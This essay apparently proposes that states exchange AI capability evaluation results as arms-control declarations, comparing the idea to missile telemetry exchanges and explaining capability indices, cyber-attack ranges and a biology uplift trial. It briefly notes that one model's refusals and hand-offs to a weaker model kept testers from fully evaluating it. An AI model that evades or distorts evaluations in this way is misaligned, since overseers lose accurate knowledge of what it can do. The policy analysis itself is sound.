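# Capability evaluation results as the content of declarations between states on AI

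## What states declare to each other, and what an AI test result is

In arms control, a declaration is a statement of fact that one state gives another, in an agreed format, about its own capabilities or activities. Most declarations have reported counts. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, each side sent the other its totals twice a year. For 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420. States that develop advanced artificial intelligence could in principle also declare how well their systems perform on standardized tests. No two rival states are publicly known to do this today.

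A declaration may support a treaty limit, as declarations did under New START, or it may stand alone as a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which are often voluntary, lower the risk of conflict by making a state's conduct easier to interpret, without limiting its arms. Governments have imperfect knowledge of their rivals' forces and intentions, and a wrong guess can lead to a war that neither side wanted. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), dates the term's entry into diplomacy to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The act's 35 signatories agreed, on a voluntary basis, to notify each other of major military activities and to allow observers. The practice is older, since Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963. The Vienna Document of 1990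 added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file confidence-building forms about their biological work, but Puscas describes the returns as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, though unwillingness is the bigger obstacle. A state can also report no major change while its biotechnology industry is advancing rapidly, or submit wrong figures because two agencies failed to coordinate. The state that receives a false declaration often cannot tell whether it was deliberate.

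### Why counting works poorly for AI

A missile is expensive to build, and the second costs nearly as much as the first. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which a computer runs. Training the model can be very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, so one model may be running as a single copy or as a hundred thousand. Counting distinct models is not much more informative. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin cite a tally from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. Those figures don't show what the best American or British system can do, and a hundred weak models may matter less than one strong one. The total also depends on the counting rule, since ten variants trained from one parent model could count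 as ten models or as one.

A state could declare its chips, which are physical objects. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observed that efforts to detect AI misuse across borders had concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. They also expected hardware controls to fall short, since better algorithms, further training of existing models and freely available models all offer ways around them. For the same reasons, a rival could learn from a declared chip count how much computing power a state has, but not what the state's AI systems can do with it.

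Even a model's builder does not immediately know what it can do. Shoker and colleagues noted that a model's abilities are often unclear when training ends and are discovered only in later testing. Anyone who wants to declare them therefore has to test the model first.

### From a task to a score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do on a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions. For example, to measure how well a model repairs faulty software, a testing team might collect 50 small programs, each with one known bug, and write automatic checks for each program that pass only if the bug is gone. The 50 problems make up the task suite. A public task suite is usually called a benchmark.

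A language model on its own only produces text. To let it work on a program, the team needs a harness, which is the software around the model during a test or in use, including its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. In this test, the harness gives the model a description of the fault, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it and stops after an hour. The team then runs the checks on the program as the model left it. The checks pass on 31 of the 50 tasks, so the score is 62 percent.

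Suppose the team changes one rule and lets the model see which checks failed and try once more. It repairs seven more programs, and the score rises from 62 percent to 38 out of 50, or 76 percent. The model's parameters have not changed. Each score describes the model in a harness under certain rules, and neither can be interpreted without knowing the harness and the rules.

The team could go on to reword the instructions, supply a better debugging tool, allow six hours instead of one, or train the model briefly on similar problems. This work to get a system's best performance is called elicitation. Testers rarely know when they have reached that best performance, so a score is normally closer to a lower bound than to an upper bound on what the system can do.

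Chance also affects the score. If the 50 programs are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50, or about 7 percentage points. The model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 75 percent. If a rival system solved 34 of the same programs, or 68 percent, that would not show it was better. Using ten times as many tasks would cut the standard error to about 2 points, at ten times the running cost.

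Under this proposal, a state declares what its AI systems scored, not how many it has. A usable declaration would have to include the test conditions as well as the score. For example, a state might declare that on 1 March its most capable system solved 62 percent of the tasks in a named version of a named suite, using a named harness, with one attempt per task and one hour per attempt. Rival states have exchanged performance measurements before, in the form of missile flight data. Others can watch a missile flight test from outside, but an AI test can take place in a data centre without anyone outside the building knowing.

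Such a declaration is meant to correct bad guesses. A government that overrates its rival's AI may rush its own systems into service, and one that underrates it may be caught by surprise. Some participants in the 2023 workshop countered that states often hold back from military escalation precisely because they distrust their own estimates of an adversary, and that very good information could remove that hesitation. The proceedings support disclosure on the ground that accurate information generally favours stability. That seems right when both sides learn something, but it is less obvious when one side learns that it is far ahead.

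### Earlier proposals to share evaluations

The idea that states or laboratories should share evaluations is a few years old, and early proposals did not go as far as declaring scores. In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California convened a workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants listed measures that companies or governments could adopt, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, and "dataset and evaluation sharing". The last mainly meant that laboratories would pool dangerous requests so that all of them could check whether their models refuse to answer. The proceedings also suggest that states describe to each other how they test AI systems for safety.

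Participants stopped there, arguing that research into a model's safety is largely separate from research into its performance, so rivals could cooperate on safety while revealing little about performance. They added that states are often reluctant to enter agreements that demand much transparency about national capabilities. A capability score is information about performance, so it is the kind of information participants expected states to guard.

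The proceedings came closest to capability scores in their discussion of system cards, documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, limits and adversarial test results. A system card can show a model's capabilities without revealing the research details a competitor would need to copy it. But outsiders have trouble checking its contents. Shoker and colleagues warned that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report, and recommended joint testing exercises alongside the cards.

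In late May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from all the United Nations regional groups to rate possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Voluntary publication of best practices for AI testing and evaluation averaged 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Only two measures, both concerning national AI strategies, scored higher on acceptability. The least acceptable, at 2.5, was a new UN group of governmental experts on confidence-building measures for AI. Puscas calls the results illustrative because the participants did not represent the whole UN membership, and the workshop ratings do not commit any government.

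None of the measures on UNIDIR's list involved a state revealing a test result, but two of the ratings hint at how delegates might have received one that did. Delegates found it more acceptable to fund training for people who review the legality of AI weapons (3.3) than to publish outline information about their own reviews (3.0), and Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. The gap is small, but a test score would reveal much more than an outline of procedure.

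The third proposal came from Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, after the Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan. The plan provided for testing the most advanced models at home and for American leadership in international standards, but Reynolds criticized it for not connecting the two. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* recommends internationally accepted benchmarks for AI in national-security work. One would measure whether a model that advises on foreign policy leans towards escalation, and another whether an AI-assisted early-warning system performs as expected and cannot set off an accidental nuclear launch. Every state has an interest in its rivals doing well on these tests of reliability, which is not true of tests of offensive ability. Reynolds warned that governments might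 still hide poorly performing systems to protect their reputations, or decline to take part to avoid exposing what they have. In response, he argued that repeated dealings between states can reveal common interests and make agreements easier to enforce.

### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

The United States and China took up AI testing in much more general terms in the autumn of 2026. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held unofficial meetings on AI since 2019, and the two governments had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September,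 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed.

The White House confirmed it five days later, after Trump received Xi in Washington. Its fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.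 Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

An incident notice reports something that has already gone wrong, while a capability score describes what a system can do even if nothing has. Both depend on information that companies hold. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Beijing has wider powers over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. Either government would have to obtain its own country's scores before it could declare them.

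Testing became part of the talks on 10 November. In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the example of the 50 faulty programs, the practices would be how the team chose the bugs and wrote the checks, how long it let the model work and how many attempts it allowed. A government could share all of that with a rival without disclosing its score, such as whether its model repaired 31 programs or 5. Common practices would make any scores exchanged later far easier to interpret, but nothing in Bessent's statement commits either side to exchanging scores.

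Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The public accounts do not mention an exchange of testing practices or results.

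The two presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Early that month, their governments were publicly disputing trade. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that China had protested against an American warning to companies about new Chinese regulations, with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. Neither government had by then announced a date for exchanging testing practices.

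## Missile flight data: when rivals exchanged performance measurements

For fifteen years, until December 2009, the United States and Russia gave each other recordings from test flights of their long-range missiles under START, the 1991 treaty that New START later replaced. The recordings are the nearest precedent for a declared AI score because they showed how well a weapon performed, not just how many a state had.

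### What a test flight reveals

Instruments aboard a missile measure its acceleration and temperatures and record when its stages separate. A transmitter broadcasts the readings to receivers on the ground or at sea, and engineers analyse them to find out how the missile performed. These readings are usually called telemetry (U.S. State Department, *New START Treaty and Telemetry*, 2010). A rival with a suitably placed antenna can record the same signal.

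A rival can use a missile's flight data to estimate its launch weight, how long its fuel burned and how often it manoeuvred to release warheads, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service. The rival can also estimate throw-weight, the weight a missile can send towards its targets once its rocket stages have burned out, including the warheads and the mechanism that releases them.

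As a simplified example, suppose a missile's last stage burns 6 tonnes of propellant at constant thrust, and its acceleration rises from 20 to 50 metres per second squared as the fuel runs out. Thrust equals mass times acceleration, so the mass is the thrust divided by 20 at the start of the burn and the thrust divided by 50 at the end. These differ by the 6 tonnes of propellant, which gives a thrust of 200,000 newtons, a starting mass of 10 tonnes and a final mass of 4 tonnes. If the empty stage weighs 1 tonne, the remaining 3 tonnes are payload. If a warhead with its share of the release mechanism weighs at least 300 kilograms, the missile can carry at most ten that far, even if it released only three in the test.

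### The dispute over encrypted signals

SALT II, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles and restricted changes to their characteristics, so each side had reason to study the other's test flights to check compliance. The treaty banned each side from deliberately withholding telemetry when that would impede verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did not specify which readings verification required. The state conducting the test therefore decided for itself what to encrypt.

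The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its terms. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet encryption of missile test data violated those terms. Moscow denied it and asked which measurements the Americans were missing. American officials would not say, because a list would have revealed what their listening posts could pick up.

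An agreement requiring states to disclose all "relevant" AI test results would have the same flaw. Each state would decide which of its own results were relevant, and a rival that objected might have to reveal what it already knew.

### The nuclear explosions of 1988

During that dispute, the two governments also argued over the size of each other's underground nuclear tests, which the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from a distance using seismic waves, and the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

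The estimates depended on local geology. Seismologists relate the magnitude of the waves to the explosion's yield roughly by magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield), where *a* depends on the rock at and beneath the test site. American scientists knew *a* well for their own site in Nevada, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits the waves more efficiently. If *a* were 0.3 higher there, an analyst who used the Nevada value would overstate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

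In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the team could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without making assumptions about distant rock. Each side could compare that figure with its seismic recordings. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

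Rivals could calibrate AI scores in a similar way. Suppose American testers download a Chinese model and get it to solve 40 percent of a task suite, while its developers, who know it better, get 55 percent. If both teams tested it together and found out why their results differed, the Americans could correct their estimates of other Chinese models. But one shared test would calibrate much less in AI than it did at Semipalatinsk, because the properties of the rock at a test site stay the same from one explosion to the next, whereas the gap between two teams' results may change with every model.

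### The START rules, step by step

START largely removed the discretion that SALT II had left to the tester. It required each side to take measurements aboard the missile on every flight test and to broadcast all of them. It prohibited encryption, jamming, narrow beams that only the tester's own receivers could pick up, and capsules that would bring a recording back to earth in place of a broadcast.

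Neither side had to take any particular measurement, however. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an American commentary on the treaty's detailed rules, covers flights that produced no useful measurements. The tester would still have to give the other side a record of the missile's acceleration, based on its engineers' estimates.

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out narrow exceptions to open broadcasting. A warhead falling back into the atmosphere is surrounded by charged gas that blocks radio signals, so the tester could store readings from that phase on board and recover them later. The tester could also encrypt some readings from retired missile types, and from at most two flights a year of one existing type. It had to name that type and could not switch to another until the named one was retired. Even on those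 flights, it could encrypt only readings from the missile's front section after separation, never those from the stages or the mechanism that releases the warheads, which a rival could use to work out throw-weight and count warheads.

After the flight, the tester had 65 days, originally 50, to send tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. Each tape came with a summary that had to identify any gaps in the recording and, where possible, explain them. If the recipient found a tape incomplete or too poor to process, it could complain, and the tester had to explain the fault or supply a new copy.

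A tape of radio signals is of little use without an explanation of how to read it, so the tester had to describe the signal's format and how it encoded the numbers. It had to identify individual readings and supply the factors for converting them into physical units only where the other side needed them to work out acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of warheads. Each side therefore received a complete recording but was told how to interpret only part of it. The tester also had to send its own calculations of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values per second, normally accurate to within a tenth of a metre per second squared.

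The two countries used different recording equipment, so each demonstrated its machines to the other, in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993. An annex to the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* then required each government to deliver and install playback equipment in the other's country at its own expense. Another annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred the recipient from publishing the data unless both sides agreed, but the state that had conducted the test could still publish its own data.

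These rules let a recipient check the data by comparing the tape with its own recording of the broadcast and with radar tracks of the flight. The tester's calculation of the acceleration had to agree with all three. Most analysts, according to the Congressional Research Service, think that the data gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have eased suspicion and discouraged worst-case estimates. This judgement cannot be tested, because nobody can observe the same fifteen years without the tapes.

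### What New START kept

Both governments needed the tapes because START limited the total throw-weight of deployed missiles and assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. New START has no limit on throw-weight, doesn't use the largest number of warheads seen in a test to set how many a missile is counted as carrying, and allows new types of missile. Robert Gates, then US secretary of defense, said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty, and the US State Department took the same position in its fact sheet.

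Russia wanted to stop exchanging telemetry altogether. It was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so an equal obligation would reveal more about Russia's missiles. American negotiators insisted on keeping some exchange, which Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher described as part of confidence building. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, observed during the negotiations that the administration was also under domestic pressure to keep START's telemetry rules, partly because some senators were expected to object if the rules were dropped.

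The two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, set the number each year, and the launching state chose which of its flights to share. The treaty's *Annex on Telemetric Information* allowed it to encrypt or otherwise conceal data from any flight it did not plan to share, and the exchange excluded readings from the warheads.

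A state could therefore comply by handing over data on an old missile that its rival had watched for decades, while concealing flights of a new one. The small number of launches covered made this easier. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the exchange at one launch by each side from the previous year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported the same number for 2013. One fully recorded flight of a current missile could be informative, so The Daily Signal, a conservative news site that opposed the treaty's verification rules as weak, went too far when it complained that a single launch each deprived the exchange of its value for transparency. But each state chose which of its own launches to share, and it had the most reason to pick an uninformative one.

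The exchange ended in 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty early that year and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine before it would return. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that Russia also stopped sending data and telemetry. On 1 June the United States announced that it would withhold its telemetry too. According to Inside Defense, the treaty required an exchange only on an agreed number of launches, and Russia had refused to attend the commission that set the number. The telemetry exchange had not caused the dispute, but it depended on the treaty and broke down with it. Washington said it would continue to notify Moscow of missile launches, a simpler commitment that survived, at least on the American side, under a separate agreement from 1988.

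New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally. Trump called for a new and improved treaty instead. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable for the dialogue.

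### How far the comparison with AI holds

START required a state that tested a missile to hand over a recording of the flight data so that the recipient could do its own calculations, whereas a state that declares an AI score has already done the calculation. If a government declares that its model repaired 31 of 50 faulty programs, its rival cannot recount them or learn whether a check wrongly passed a program that still had its bug. START did require one processed result, the acceleration profile, but the recipient could test it against the raw data. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a closer parallel to a bare score. It limited deployed long-range warheads without defining them, so each side declared the number it wished to count, and the other could not confirm it.

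Missile data also describe physical quantities. A throw-weight of 3 tonnes is the same whether Russia or the United States measures it, and it limits how many warheads the missile can carry, whatever the tester chose to put on it. An AI score depends on the tasks chosen, and a test built on 50 faulty programs may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a large, badly documented system. No equivalent of throw-weight is known for AI models. A score is closer to a lower bound on a model's capability than to an upper bound, which makes it weaker evidence than a telemetry tape even when the declaring state is honest.

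Both sides could detect each other's missile launches by satellite and radar, and START required recordings from every test, so neither government could share data only from the flights that suited it. AI tests can take place unseen, so a state might run the 50 programs ten times, score between 54 and 70 percent, and declare the highest or lowest score, whichever it preferred. Its rival would not know about the other nine runs. New START let a state choose which flights to share data from, but its rival still knew how many there had been.

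START's limits also determined which measurements mattered. Because negotiators wanted throw-weight and warhead numbers, they could list exactly which readings the tester had to explain. No treaty limits AI capability, so a declared score would resemble the voluntary part of New START, where a government shares data only to reassure. That precedent is discouraging because the exchange shrank to one launch a year almost as soon as verification no longer depended on it. But the American government fought to keep it, which suggests that officials saw some value in performance data even without a limit to check.

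### Transcripts and logs as the raw record

The AI counterpart of a telemetry tape is the complete log of a test. For each of the 50 programs, the log would contain the instructions the model received, every command it issued and the results, any text it wrote, the time of each step and the output of the final checks. The log would also have to identify the model and harness versions.

A rival with these logs could recount the 31 successes and also learn things that the score of 62 percent doesn't show. It might find that on four of the 19 failures the debugging tool crashed before the model had finished. If the model would have repaired those four programs with a working tool, its score would have been 35 out of 50, or 70 percent. The rival might also find that the model stopped early on several tasks, or that it reproduced a published repair it had memorized.

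Logs would also reveal far more than telemetry did. They contain the test problems, and a rival could train its own model on these, which would spoil the suite for later comparisons. They show the harness and the instructions that got the best work out of the model. They also include the model's answers, which a rival could train its own model to imitate. Sharing logs from tests of dangerous abilities would be worse, because the log of a successful network attack contains the attack itself, whereas flight data did not give a rival the missile.

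START's partial key would be of limited help in exchanging AI evaluation logs. Under START, the tester could hand over a whole tape and decline to explain most of the readings on it. A log in ordinary language can be read without a key, so the declaring state would have to delete whatever it wanted to protect, and the recipient could not tell whether a deleted passage contained a secret or something embarrassing. A rule against publication, like START's, would keep the test problems from the public but not from the rival government, which the declaring state worries about most.

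As a middle course, a state could share a table with one row for each task, listing the result, the time taken and the number of commands. A rival could then recompute the score and check that no run exceeded an hour. But such a table is easy to fabricate, and the rival would have no broadcast to check it against, as it would with a missile test.

Inspectors could instead read a sample of the full logs on the declaring state's premises. START similarly used random, short-notice inspections to confirm that deployed missiles carried no more warheads than the two sides' database listed. If a state forged 10 of its 50 logs and inspectors chose 5 at random, they would pick at least one forgery about 69 percent of the time. If they chose 10, the figure would rise to about 92 percent. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a forged log when they read it, which is much harder than counting warheads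 on a missile. Inspectors who watched the test, or ran it jointly with the declaring state, would not have to rely on spotting forgeries in the logs.

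## General capability indices and dangerous-capability scores

States that agree to exchange scores still have to choose what to test. They could declare a capability index, which combines a model's results on many task suites into one number. Or they could declare dangerous-capability scores, which are results on tasks that stand for a specific harm, such as a network attack or help with making a virus. An index describes how advanced a state's AI is in general, while a dangerous-capability score is closer to what a rival government fears.

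### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 task suites, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. No single suite could compare all models, old and new, because a suite that separates this year's best models was far too hard for the best models of three years ago, and few models have attempted every suite.

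Epoch adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each suite has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a suite is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the suite's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a steeper slope means the score climbs faster around that point. Epoch compares two suites with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. For a model at 167, the formula gives about 85 percent on WeirdML and 99 percent on ARC-AGI, so a better model would score almost the same on ARC-AGI.

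The method can compare two models that have taken no suite in common, if other models' results link those suites. Suppose every slope is 0.1. Model A scores 73 percent on an easy suite, which puts it 10 points above that suite's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy suite and 50 percent on a hard one. That puts it 20 points above the easy suite and level with the hard one, so the hard suite is 20 points more difficult. Model C has taken only the hard suite and scores 73 percent, which puts it 10 points above the hard suite, 30 above the easy one and 20 above model A.

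Epoch estimates values for all models and suites together, which yields a range of plausible values for each. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a value of 167 on Epoch AI's page about the model. Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Small differences like this are normal because Epoch refits all the values together when it adds results, so a model's value can change even if its own scores stay the same. A declaration would have to name the edition of the index as well as the value. The statistical uncertainty is larger. In Epoch's table, Claude Fable 5,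 an Anthropic model from June 2026, has a value of 162.5 and a 90 percent range of about 159 to 166. If rival states declared values two points apart, neither could be confident of being ahead.

The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by the time they take skilled humans. If that still held, 17 points would mean tasks about ten times as long. Epoch also argues that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, disputes this, arguing that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do with IQ.

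Using the same formula doesn't make two indices comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal suites, and too few results link it to the public version to compare the two directly. A government that computed an index from its own secret suites would have the same problem.

### Three measures of dangerous capability

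The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, tests AI systems' skill at network attacks on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The system must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, a 32-step task that involves exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up of five separate runs, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

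*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of AISI's results, estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack. By March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 15.6 steps when it had extra time, and its best run reached 22. No public model had finished. An average of 15.6 out of 32 steps does not mean that the model could steal half the data, since it never reached the end. Counting steps separates models that would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test, so a rival state can be warned before any model succeeds.

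Two reports on the same kind of test can be hard to combine. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) left this result out of its analysis because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

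A knowledge test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test or LAB-Bench, is much simpler to run. The tester gives a model written questions, for instance about why a laboratory procedure failed, and counts the share of correct answers. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of this kind, but the questions cover facts and short tasks, so the scores do not measure whether a beginner with the model's help could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

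Finding that out requires a controlled trial of uplift, meaning the improvement that access to AI brings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. It involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, of whom 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

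Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so they do not show that AI was useless.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent against 55) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing how few people finished, estimated a typical gain of 1.4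 times, with a range that included no gain.

The trial also differed from what a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Many used the models lightly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The models date from mid-2025, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated the trial with 2026 models.

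Exercises that rely on estimates are faster. In November 2026 Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology and chemistry scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a comparison group, the time saved is a matter of opinion, and a rival government would have little reason to trust graders chosen by the declaring side.

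### What each kind of score would give a rival

A government can learn from an index value roughly how capable the other side's best model is. It can also use Epoch's curves to convert the value into an expected score on each suite in the index. But it cannot learn from the value whether the model can break into a power company. A result on The Last Ones is more direct evidence of that, although an undefended simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. The same result would reveal almost nothing about biology, so a state would need to declare a separate score for each harm that worried its rival.

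A large lead on a general capability index may turn into economic and military strength over years. But a model that can complete a network attack unaided can do harm as soon as somebody uses it, and a rival state may want to patch its own systems immediately. There is therefore a stronger case for including dangerous-capability scores in a security agreement, but they are also harder to share.

A general capability index can use published test suites, which both sides can read and run. Publishing the attack tasks and biological questions behind dangerous-capability scores could help criminals and let a state train its models on them before the next test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) points to a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological, chemical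 and cyber data. That may be enough for friendly governments, but a rival that couldn't see the tasks would have to take their difficulty on trust.

A suspicious government could find much to dispute in either kind of measure. It could question which test suites an index includes, and developers may publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests. Scores also depend on the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a harness designed for OpenAI's models, but 62.7 percent with a neutral one.

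The result of an attack is clearer, because the system either reached the database or did not, but the score can depend heavily on the number of attempts. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes if it succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of success in each attempt would pass about 81 percent of the time. AISI's average over single attempts would show the same model failing most of the time.

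Safeguards can also make a declared score misleading. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to a weaker model, so independent testers could not fully evaluate it. If a state declared Fable's score on an attack suite, the score would be accurate for the product but a poor measure of the underlying model, so the declaration would have to state which safeguards were active.

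### Whether a general index can stand in for dangerous-capability tests

Since indices are easier to share, states might prefer to declare an index and let rivals infer the rest. There is some support for the idea. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench, a suite of complete attacks on simulated systems, and Epoch collected the results that developers had published. Four of those results can be set beside a value from Epoch's general index:

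| Model | General index | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 (as Fable 5) | 36.7% |

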